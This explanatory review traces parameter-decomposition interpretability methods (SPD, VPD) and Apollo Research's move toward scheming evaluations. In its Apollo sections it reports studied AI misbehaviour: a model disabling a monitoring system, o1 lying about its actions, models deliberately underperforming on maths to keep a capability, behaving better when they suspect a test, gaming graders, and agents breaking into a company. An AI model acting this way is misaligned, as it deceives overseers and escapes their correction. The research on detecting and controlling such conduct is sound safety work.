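Suppose, though, that inputs only point in three directions, 60 degrees apart. Three subcomponents could each copy one direction, and the importance networks could switch on only the matching one, so each input would need one subcomponent instead of two. The three add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, but extra subcomponents that are never active could cancel the surplus. Random scaling breaks this scheme because it can switch on subcomponents that are supposed to be inactive. If the input is (1, 0) and one of the other two copying subcomponents also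 comes on at full strength, with everything else off, the output is (1.25, 0.43) instead of (1, 0).

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the importance networks, unlike an SAE's encoder, can be as complex as necessary because they only determine what SPD may remove.

A subcomponent can have a high importance even if the output does not depend on it. If two subcomponents do the same job, the network may work with either one missing, but they cannot both have an importance of 0, because training would then sometimes remove both at once.

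Random draws can also miss rare but damaging combinations. If 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down, random scaling typically moves the output by about 0.03. Removing only the 50 that push it down would move it by 0.5. The successor method searches for such cases.

### Toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the main toy networks from the APD study and on some harder ones. The length figures in the table compare the recovered columns of the weight matrix with the originals. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

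| Toy network | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 subcomponents, length 0.99 | length 0.89 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 subcomponents, length 1.01 | length 0.94 |
| The same two, with an identity matrix in the middle | 5 + 2 and 40 + 10 subcomponents | failed |
| 100 ReLU functions, one layer of 50 neurons | 100 input subcomponents, one rank-50 output part | one part per function, some mixed |
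| The same task, two layers | the same, spread over both layers | one part per function, more mixing |
| 102 functions, three layers of 17 neurons | 102 input parts and one rank-51 output part, over all layers | struggled |

In the first four models (two sizes, with and without an identity matrix), the recovered columns pointed in the same directions as the originals to three decimal places. The run on five features started with 20 subcomponents, and the 15 unneeded ones shrank to almost nothing.

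The identity matrix tests the argument that parts cannot keep splitting the way a transcoder's entries can if they have to add up to the weights. SPD returned two subcomponents that are always active together. Two is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can add up to a two-dimensional identity.

APD's columns came out too short because its simplicity penalty acted on the size of the components. SPD penalises only the importances, which set a lower limit on how far it can scale down each subcomponent. With an importance of 0.95 instead of 1, SPD may remove up to 5% of a subcomponent, but the subcomponent itself doesn't shrink.

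SPD also no longer needs *k*, the preset number of active components. In APD, only the selected components received a training signal on a given input. Even a subcomponent with a predicted importance of 0 is usually active at a random strength in SPD, so training can correct the prediction if it is wrong.

These changes made SPD more stable, but its results still depended on β₃. For example, if removing a subcomponent would change an output by 2, and SPD balances only the squared error against the penalty with *p* = 1, the subcomponent's importance is 0.99 when β₃ is 0.03 and about 0.6 when β₃ is 1. In the 100-function network, setting β₃ too low left several subcomponents active for the same function, while setting it too high pushed importances well below 1 and raised the output error.

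Across the toy models, the chosen β₃ ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003, though *p* also varied. Goodfire acknowledged that SPD's sensitivity to such settings was still "non-trivial". When a model's mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggested inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix, and checking whether SPD recovers it.

The two- and three-layer results also depended on the random initialization. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects through individual neurons were slightly too large, and the team did not know why.

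Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The one-layer run started with 100 subcomponents per matrix, so finding 100 in the input matrix is little evidence that SPD can work out the right number. The two-layer and three-layer runs are better evidence, because they started with 400 and 500. The tests also didn't include the hand-written network of four curves, on which APD had been very unstable.

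SPD also did not group subcomponents. In the toy networks, the team could tell which ones belonged together because they already knew the mechanisms. Shi and colleagues also list grouping among SPD's open problems. Bushnaq and colleagues added that the penalty favours mechanisms confined to a single layer. Because each importance network receives input only from its own layer, it might mark a subcomponent as necessary even when a later layer does not use that subcomponent's output.

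### A dispute over the output weights

In the 100-function network, APD had split the weights from the neurons back to the residual stream into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD instead returned 50 subcomponents that are all active together, which amounts to a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues thought a poor choice of *k* had led APD to the wrong result.

The researchers had been unsure beforehand whether this matrix should be a single part or several, so SPD's result can't be checked against a known mechanism. When β₃ was too high, SPD split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. The output errors were larger in that case, which is a reason to prefer the single part.

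A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *Stochastic parameter decomposition*, argued that the result left out the interesting half of the computation. The network starts with 100 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where a matrix can read each direction exactly, so separating the inputs is easy. The hard part is getting 100 results out of 50 neurons, and SPD returned the whole matrix for that step. The commenter expected the same for the output weights of every neuron layer in a transformer.

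The team replied that a network computing in superposition probably does use its output weights as one overall linear map, because reading out each function's result separately would add a lot of noise. An earlier theoretical construction read the results out separately until Linda Linsefors, an independent researcher, corrected the mistake. If the reply is right, a decomposition with one output part per function would be wrong, even though it is easier to read. But the theory behind the reply is about computation in superposition, and *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* had by then questioned whether this network does that. The team agreed that this made the network a worse testbed than they had hoped.

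The reader also doubted that SPD could find more subcomponents in a matrix than the matrix's larger dimension. The SPD team was confident that it could, but conceded that no toy model in the paper shows this directly. They then discussed GPT-2, which stores a consistent output for each of many known word pairs, possibly more pairs than the residual stream has dimensions. The team's first guess was that SPD should find one component per pair. This would be a good test because these functions really do compete for space.

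Shi and colleagues note that Chris Olah and others raised a broader doubt in 2025 about whether mechanisms add together in the weights at all. SPD keeps APD's assumption that they do, and a toy network built to satisfy that assumption cannot test it.

### Induction heads

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025), by two independent researchers, was the first published attempt to use SPD on transformers. It extended the method to text, where the importance of a word depends on its neighbours. In the paper's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", an importance network that takes only one token as input may give both uses of "bank" the same score, although the second matters more for what follows "manager".

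They therefore put a small attention layer in front of the importance networks, so that each score could take the other tokens into account. On texts of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from nine steps per second to six.

They tested the new version on an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, with a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and the network had to predict the token that followed the first marker. The network had two layers with one attention head each and no neurons. To solve the task, it must first record, at the position after the first marker, that the preceding token was the marker. At the final marker, it must then find that position and copy the identity of the token there.

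An attention head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, and its value matrix determines what it copies from them. SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each of the six matrices. It ended with one in every matrix except the second value matrix, which had 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith explain that this matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

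The subcomponents were active at the positions the two steps require, and the network gave nearly the same answers with only those subcomponents on. But the first layer's attention patterns differed noticeably from those of the original network, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The training loss covered only the final token, so attention elsewhere may have been free to change.

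### Two facts in GPT2-small

Christensen and Smith then used SPD on GPT2-small with two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, SPD could learn a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "basketball" or "golf" directly, without capturing how the model produces these words. To discourage this, they added losses that replace only a random selection of layers at a time and keep the original weights in the others, so a shortcut can't depend on the rest of the decomposition being in place.

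They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. They add the caveat that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens.

Three subcomponents in the first neuron layer were each specific to one athlete. Two responded to parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one to "Woods". When Christensen and Smith suppressed an athlete's directions in the original model, the probability of the right sport fell sharply for that athlete and much less for the other. They also tested the edits on 100 general facts. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it removed one direction for his first name and one for his last. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods".

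They concluded that some facts may originate as early as the first neuron layer, whereas earlier research had pointed to the middle of the network. The experiment cannot quite show this, because the suppressed directions might help the model recognise the name, in which case removing them would also damage other facts about the same person. The golf question does not rule that out, because the model has to produce the name rather than read it. Asking where Bryant was born or which team he played for would be a better test.

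Christensen and Smith described their evaluation as qualitative and limited to particular tasks, and said that even small transformers offer little ground truth to check against. Their work was also not a fully independent replication, since they often discussed it with SPD's developers and contributed to the code.

Those developers later took a stricter view of SPD's results. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, nobody had applied it to a full language model, and the work on GPT2-small covered a single layer. Christensen and Smith describe losses that replace random sets of layers, which suggests that they decomposed more than one. Either way, two sentences are far too few to show which mechanisms the model uses on ordinary text.

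In SPD, the importance function only guides the ablations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) keeps SPD's rank-one pieces but treats a mechanism as the reading direction, the writing direction and the importance function together. Researchers would then have to explain the importance function too.

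## 2025 to 2026: the interpretability researchers leave and Apollo changes course

When Goodfire published stochastic parameter decomposition in June 2025, the people who had led Apollo's interpretability work had already left. Six months earlier, Apollo had been planning to expand that work.

### Plans to expand in 2024

In its May 2024 first-year review, Apollo Research called itself an evaluation organisation but listed interpretability beside evaluations as one of its two areas of technical research. The interpretability team's priorities were to test whether white-box methods could detect weak forms of strategic deception and to continue fundamental research, since Apollo thought that sparse autoencoders might not be enough. The deception work led to the linear probes of February 2025. Apollo wanted white-box evaluations to become a useful tool and eventually a mandatory one.

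By December 2024, Apollo Research had three interpretability projects: parameter decomposition, deception detection, and a proposal, commissioned by a large philanthropic donor, for a programme to support mechanistic interpretability as a field. Sharkey, then Apollo's chief strategy officer, was surveying the field for this proposal in a review that became *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

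Apollo argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as work at frontier AI companies. It thought an organisation outside those companies should improve interpretability methods and look for flaws in them, and it wanted to be that organisation. It hoped to diversify its interpretability projects and expand the team, and was looking for a large funder to support this.

Apollo, however, typically had only enough money for about nine months, and was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring gifts of at least a million dollars. It described its salaries as uncompetitive.

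### Three researchers move to Goodfire

The move happened in the first half of 2025. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, November 2024) lists Braun and Bushnaq as Apollo staff. Sharkey signed Apollo's December 2024 update, and all three published attribution-based parameter decomposition from Apollo in January 2025.

Sharkey explained the decision in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz. He and his colleagues had concluded that Apollo should "really double down on the evals side of things". He said this left his team "a bit in the lurch", but that everyone agreed it was the right step. He already knew Goodfire well, because he had introduced two of its founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other. McGrath had been one of Apollo's official advisers in 2024. Sharkey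 said he was still somewhat involved with Apollo.

He named only himself, Braun and Bushnaq as having moved. Chughtai, who worked on the deception probes, later went to Google DeepMind. Heimersheim, Mendel and Goldowsky-Dill were not in the group that joined Goodfire, and Apollo's two main updates of 2026 do not mention them. Heimersheim kept working on the same questions and supervised the 2025 study that cast doubt on one of the toy networks used to test parameter decomposition.

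Apollo has not explained the change. The index of Apollo's organisational posts has no entry between December 2024 and November 2025, and the 2026 updates do not discuss the departures. Sharkey also does not explain why Apollo chose to concentrate on evaluations, so any further reason is conjecture.

Funding is the most plausible guess at why the researchers left. Apollo's later updates mention no large funder for interpretability, and the team needed much more compute to apply its methods to real language models. Labenz suggested that Goodfire's $50 million fundraising round had made the move more attractive, and that access to private capital could matter for scaling the research. Sharkey agreed "100%", though he did not present this as the reason for leaving. Higher pay could also have played a part, but nobody involved has said so.

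Another possible reason is that the evaluations were going well. Governments and AI companies were paying for them, and Apollo had just tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Disappointment with interpretability seems less likely to have been decisive, because in December 2024 Apollo already knew the weaknesses of the local interaction basis and of its first deception probes and still wanted to expand the team.

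### What the evaluations team had found

By then, Apollo's evaluations team was mainly studying scheming, which Apollo defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models in agentic tasks where deception could help them reach a goal. Several schemed when the researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* gives the example of Claude 3 Opus disabling a monitoring system. When researchers questioned o1 afterwards, it lied about its actions in more than 85% of cases.

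Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours in 2025 about a test in which the researchers gave the models no goal to protect. The models learned from their surroundings that their developers would remove their ability to do maths if they did too well on ten maths questions. They often reasoned that they wanted to keep the ability, worked out all the answers, and then deliberately got six wrong.

These results changed Apollo's evaluation plans. Balesni and colleagues had described three arguments that a developer could use to show that a model is safe:

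- the model cannot scheme;
- the model could not do serious harm by scheming;
- the developer's controls would stop it.

Apollo Research concluded that the first argument no longer worked for the most capable models. It planned to test whether models could sabotage AI research, and later whether controls would work against a model that was good at scheming. In the meantime, it recommended monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

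In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI to test a form of training meant to prevent scheming. The training reduced covert behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it, according to Apollo's list of its studies, *Scheming research*. The models' ability to recognise tests also made the results harder to interpret. To examine this, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

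Both edits indicate that o3 behaved better when it thought someone was testing it. This partly supports Apollo's founding argument, but it doesn't show that models can fool every test, since Apollo discovered this behaviour by testing o3, though the experiment depended on editing the model's reasoning as well as observing its behaviour.

The same list includes assessments from August 2024 to July 2026 for 16 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Apollo found strong awareness of evaluations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In May it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen so far.

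### A company with three teams

On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. A little over a year earlier, it had secured non-profit status in the United States and planned to become independent of its fiscal sponsor, the charity that held its funds.

Apollo Research (2026) gave three reasons for the new form. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than it could meet as a non-profit, safety work in general needed to be much larger, and it expected AI safety to become a large market that it could help to shape. It had raised a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy would still pay for part of its research and its governance work. It said it was putting more money into research, evaluations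 and governance, but did not mention interpretability.

The company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. To protect its mission, it reserved two board seats for independent directors, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. One of the seats is for when the board grows to six. The first independent director was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had advised Apollo since 2024. Apollo had not yet decided what would happen to the non-profit, but said the non-profit's remaining money would go towards the same mission.

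Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team. The monitoring team makes Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks undesirable actions or records them for later analysis. Watcher does a similar job to the light check that Hobbhahn imagined in 2023, but it monitors the agent's actions instead of the model's internals.

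Even evaluations were now the scheming team's second priority, after what Apollo calls the science of scheming. Apollo's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) proposes predicting which kinds of training will produce scheming before anyone trains the model, because a capable schemer would try to avoid detection afterwards. Apollo started with oversight gaming, in which a model works out what its graders reward and acts accordingly. Researchers planned to build small models that learn this behaviour and measure how it changes with scale. Apollo gave a hypothetical example in which a model that learns to game one training environment then games others, so that gaming could spread quickly as environments are added.

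If this research works, developers would rely less on detecting deception in finished models, but researchers still need a way to tell whether a model is gaming its graders.

### Detection tools that may stop working

For now, that evidence comes largely from chains of thought. Apollo's January agenda described them as a window that might close as models become more capable. By then, some were already hard to read. Hobbhahn gave 80,000 Hours an example that included the words "lighten disclaim overshadow intangible", and asked whether anyone could tell from it if the model had schemed. In the May update, Apollo called detecting oversight gaming a key open question, "especially as chain-of-thought legibility and faithfulness degrade". A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

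A week later, Apollo returned to the idea of looking inside models. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should assume that models always recognise tests and that this affects the results. It says evaluators should at least be able to read the unedited chain of thought, fine-tune the model, study versions with weaker safeguards and examine its activations.

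The request for activations comes closest to the founding argument. Apollo reasoned that safety training can stop a model from expressing a misaligned goal without removing the goal's internal representation, so interpretability techniques might reveal a deceptive aim behind harmless answers. It cited Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, where probes and a tool that describes activations in words found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for explicit recognition. Apollo also wanted evaluators to have the same controls as a developer's own staff for weakening a model's awareness of tests. When Anthropic weakened this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased.

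Apollo's claim that training hides less in activations than in outputs is reasonable, but Apollo offered no direct comparison. Access to activations also helps only if the methods for reading them are good enough, and Apollo's own probe had struggled with models trained to lie. The January agenda includes white-box interventions among the ways to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, with the caution that none of the techniques is likely to work indefinitely.

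On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn testified before a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the July break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents dominated the discussion. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. To show how fast capabilities were moving, he said that Claude had sped up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

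The UK's AI Security Institute supported his warning with its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Apollo supported this because testing only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such incidents begin much earlier in development, when companies use new models internally. The safety of that use also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover.

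Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers should be able to make: training did not reward subverting the developer, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and people would detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim requires that the models' reasoning stay legible. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives evaluators the job of verifying or refuting such claims and publishing the result.

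Apollo's calls for embedded evaluators put less emphasis on internals than its May post did. For its proposed assessments of whole training runs, Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* lists intermediate checkpoints (saved versions of a model), transcripts from training, training environments, reward signals and fine-tuning data, but not activations. An evaluator with a checkpoint's weights could compute activations, but one who can only prompt it could not. Employee-level access might also cover them, depending on the terms.

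Apollo got its first such arrangement on 16 November. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with three other assessors, including Goodfire, which had hired Apollo's former interpretability leaders. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, contact with researchers and computing power for independent tests. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the models' internals. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training, and thezvi thought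 this looked much like contract work. Goodfire's work is not the independent check on deception that Apollo had in mind in 2023.

thezvi welcomed the four assessments but argued that they fell well short of the promised employee-level access, because they were short, limited whom assessors could talk to and gave no access to the company's internal chat. Mikita Balesni, who had run behavioural evaluations at Apollo and later worked at OpenAI, made a similar complaint. In his last week at OpenAI, he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and had asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already promised it publicly. Nobody, he wrote, had a good answer.

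## May 2026: decomposing the weights of a language model

In May 2026 Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and five co-authors decomposed every layer of a small language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is abbreviated VPD because APD already stood for their first method. VPD keeps the rank-one subcomponents and predicted importances of stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), and differs mainly in how it tests the predictions.

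### Searching for the worst ablation

SPD's random scaling worked on toy networks but missed serious faults on language models. The team searched deliberately and found ways of scaling down supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random guessing.

VPD makes the search part of training. As in SPD, a number *r* for each subcomponent sets its strength between its importance *g* and full strength. In one run of the network, the values of *r* are random, as before. In another, an optimiser calculates how a slight change in each *r* would affect the output error, then changes them all in the direction that increases it. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength whatever its *r*. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances to reduce this worst-case error.

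However, a search without limits would be too strict. In the earlier example of 100 unimportant subcomponents that each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down, the shifts may be harmless interference from circuits the network isn't using, as in the grid of nine neurons that handled twelve tasks. An optimiser that could choose new values for every text could line up these shifts and make a good decomposition fail the test. The team wanted to catch faults that affect many texts, so for evaluation they allow only one set of values per batch of texts. Removing the 50 subcomponents that push down on one text moves the output there by 0.5, but typically moves it by only 0.05 on another text, where a different half push down. During training, VPD carries its values of *r* over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step, which takes less compute than starting afresh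 each time.

The restriction also matches how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents for every text, and would need to know that this doesn't affect the model's knowledge of other subjects.

### Five losses

With the settings the team used, the training loss is

loss = 0.5 × (output error, worst-case scaling) + 0.5 × (output error, random scaling) + 0.0002 × (sum of *g*ᵖ) + 0.0001 × (frequency penalty) + 10⁷ × (average squared leftover)

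Both output errors are KL divergences from the original model's predictions. For each token, VPD scales a random selection of the weight matrices and leaves the rest unchanged. SPD ran the network separately for every matrix, which would take a lot of compute in a language model.

The leftover, or delta component, is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents. VPD counts it as one more part, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. Its importance is fixed at 0, so the random and worst-case scaling can both remove it, and training has to move everything the network needs into the subcomponents. Because the leftover can have any rank, it could hide complicated computations, so the last term also penalises its size.

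Some rank-one matrices did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. The frequency penalty favours splitting these matrices, which the ordinary sparsity penalty does not. Suppose a subcomponent is fully important on eight tokens in a batch, four for each job. The ordinary penalty is 8 whether or not VPD splits it. The frequency penalty multiplies each use by log₂(1 + the number of uses in the batch), which gives 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6 in total for the two halves. The team offers a theoretical reason for the logarithm, that more frequently used parts need more precise weights, but arrived at it largely by trial and error.

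The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty on an importance of 0.01 from 0.0001 to 0.16, so VPD can explore early on but must eventually either use a subcomponent or leave it out.

A single eight-layer transformer now predicts all the importances, replacing SPD's many small networks. It reads the activations that enter every matrix at every token, including later tokens, so it avoids the problem SPD had with importance networks that could see only their own layer. But the dimensions the team lists imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. If researchers also have to understand the importance function, as *Weights Read and Write Features* proposed, that is a much larger job than it was for SPD.

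The team also found that SPD had made training unstable by letting the scaling factors fall slightly below zero, which it did to keep training from stalling. Once they kept the factors from going negative, most of the false splitting that SPD had shown under too strong a sparsity penalty disappeared.

### Grouping the subcomponents

SPD left researchers to group the subcomponents into mechanisms, and VPD adds a procedure for doing this. The procedure sums APD's description length over many tokens, with a setting α that determines how much each rank adds to the total. Every subcomponent starts as its own group. The procedure then merges pairs until only one group is left, choosing each merge at random but mostly from the handful that give the lowest total. The result is the grouping at the point where further merging began to increase the total.

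One group in the language model consists of subcomponents from two attention layers that all respond to left angle brackets. But the procedure compares importances only on the same token, so it can't group the parts of a mechanism, such as an induction head, when those parts act on different tokens. The team did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found single subcomponents were usually interpretable.

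### The decomposed model

The team trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights on an uncopyrighted part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They did not decompose the table that turns tokens into vectors and back, which holds about 39 million weights. The other 28 million form 24 matrices. Each layer has a query, key, value and output matrix for attention, and an input and output matrix for its neurons.

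VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 are important for a given token. That is eight or nine per matrix, whereas most of the matrices could have a rank of up to 768. The last layer uses 92 per token and the second layer uses 19.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents are on. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

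| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 20%. By the same measure, OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 10% with one layer replaced, while VPD recovers 8 to 27% with all four replaced. The team thought this favoured VPD, but warned that the percentages are comparable only if both models were trained with similar efficiency. The comparison between a tiny model and one of the largest of its time is therefore very rough.

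The decomposition does less well on the worst-case test, which searches for harmful ways to scale the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, removing all the decomposed weights gives about 67. Some combinations of scalings therefore still wreck the output, even though the search must use the same values for the whole batch.

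The team does not think complete robustness is desirable, for the reason given above, and has no firm rule for how much is enough. They suggest asking whether the decomposition holds up under the ablations people would actually perform. That test is sensible for someone editing a model. It is less reassuring for an auditor who needs to know that the unimportant parts play no role, because that claim fails here.

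### Comparisons with transcoders

The team compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder replaces one neuron layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers, as in Anthropic's attribution graphs. In each test, they replaced all four neuron layers and measured the rise in loss.

VPD increased the loss less than equally sparse transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations. This held whether the team measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per neuron layer or active weights. The team conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because VPD trains on the model's output, which is also what the test measures.

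They then trained transcoders on the output too. When earlier layers have also been replaced, a transcoder can receive either the altered activations, errors included, or the clean activations from the original model. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders trained in each of these ways, with ranges covering different levels of sparsity.

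| Method | Tested on altered input | Tested on clean input | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, trained on altered input | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | |
| Transcoder, trained on clean input | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | |
| Transcoder, trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders outperform VPD when they are tested under the conditions they were trained in, and VPD loses its overall lead. When the conditions differ, the transcoders' results get several times worse. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. A transcoder trained on altered input evidently learns to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders, much as Apollo's pure end-to-end SAEs reached the right output through different computations.

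The team attributes VPD's stability partly to its parts being pieces of the original weights, so any selection of them is still a version of the same network. But VPD also trains on random selections of matrices, which resemble all three conditions, and none of the transcoders trained on such a mixture. A transcoder trained on all three might also be more stable. VPD also had the advantage of more training data, with about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each) compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

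To compare interpretability, the team gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent or transcoder entry was active, plus one intruder on which it was not, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the output, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. They defended this cutoff by noting that dropping those importances raises the loss by only 0.01. The test does not measure whether a language model can explain what a subcomponent does. The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents, then checked some by hand and found that Gemini had missed that two subcomponents mostly respond to a position near the start of the text.

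### Splitting and random starts

Bushnaq had argued that parts cannot keep splitting if they must add up to the weights. The team tested this directly by training VPD with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time. When the team made the transcoders' dictionaries eight times larger, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion.

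They also checked whether one part in a small decomposition corresponds to several in a large one, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. Of the entries in the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

This second result is weaker than it looks, because VPD's parts match poorly between runs anyway. The team trained each method several times from different random starts, matched each part to its most similar counterpart in another run, and averaged the similarities.

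| Method | Average best match between runs |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |

If the closest counterpart of a typical writing direction has a similarity of only 0.48, few directions will have two counterparts above 0.5, whether or not splitting occurs. The team reports similar results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, but the steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD does not split.

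The low agreement is itself a problem. Braun and colleagues had preferred downstream SAEs partly because these SAEs learned similar features from different random starts, and VPD does not pass that test. The team replied that networks are so degenerate that a range of decompositions may be equally faithful, and that faithfulness matters more than consistency. This may be true, and it fits Bushnaq's earlier work on weights that can change without consequence. But it is hard to reconcile with Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, which concludes that parts with the right properties are "real, computational structure". If several sets of parts have those properties, the method has found only one of several valid descriptions.

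### How the model detects "it is"

The strongest argument for decomposing weights comes from attention, where SAEs and transcoders had struggled with computations that several heads share. VPD treats an attention matrix like any other weight matrix, so a subcomponent can span any number of the heads in its layer.

In the model's second layer, VPD uses 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents. The attention score between two tokens, before the softmax, then becomes a sum over all 720 pairs of query and key subcomponents:

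score = sum over pairs of (query activation at the later token) × (overlap in this head) × (key activation at the earlier token)

The overlap measures how well the two writing directions line up, and depends on the distance between the tokens. The team used this sum to work out what query subcomponent 308 does. It proceeds as follows:

1. The subcomponent is strongly active on linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems".
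2. On most of those verbs, it is not important. It matters after "it", "there" and "here", as in "it was announced" or "there is a theorem", but usually not after "he" or "she".
3. The reason is that a query has an effect only if it meets a matching key. Subcomponent 308 interacts most strongly with two keys. Key 218 is active on the word "it", and key 485 mostly on "there", but also on "here" and "it".
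4. These interactions are strongest in head 3 of the layer, weaker in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere. They raise the attention that the verb pays to the earlier word.
5. Value subcomponents carry information from that word to the verb. The same four are most likely to be important with either key, and another accompanies only key 485. They seem to carry both grammatical information and content.

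A made-up example shows why the second word matters. If the query activation on "is" is 2, the key activation on "it" is 3 and their overlap is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the attention on "it", relative to the other words, by about 20. In "he is", the key activation would be near zero, so the pair would add almost nothing. Removing the query would then change little, so the query's importance can be 0 even though "is" activates it.

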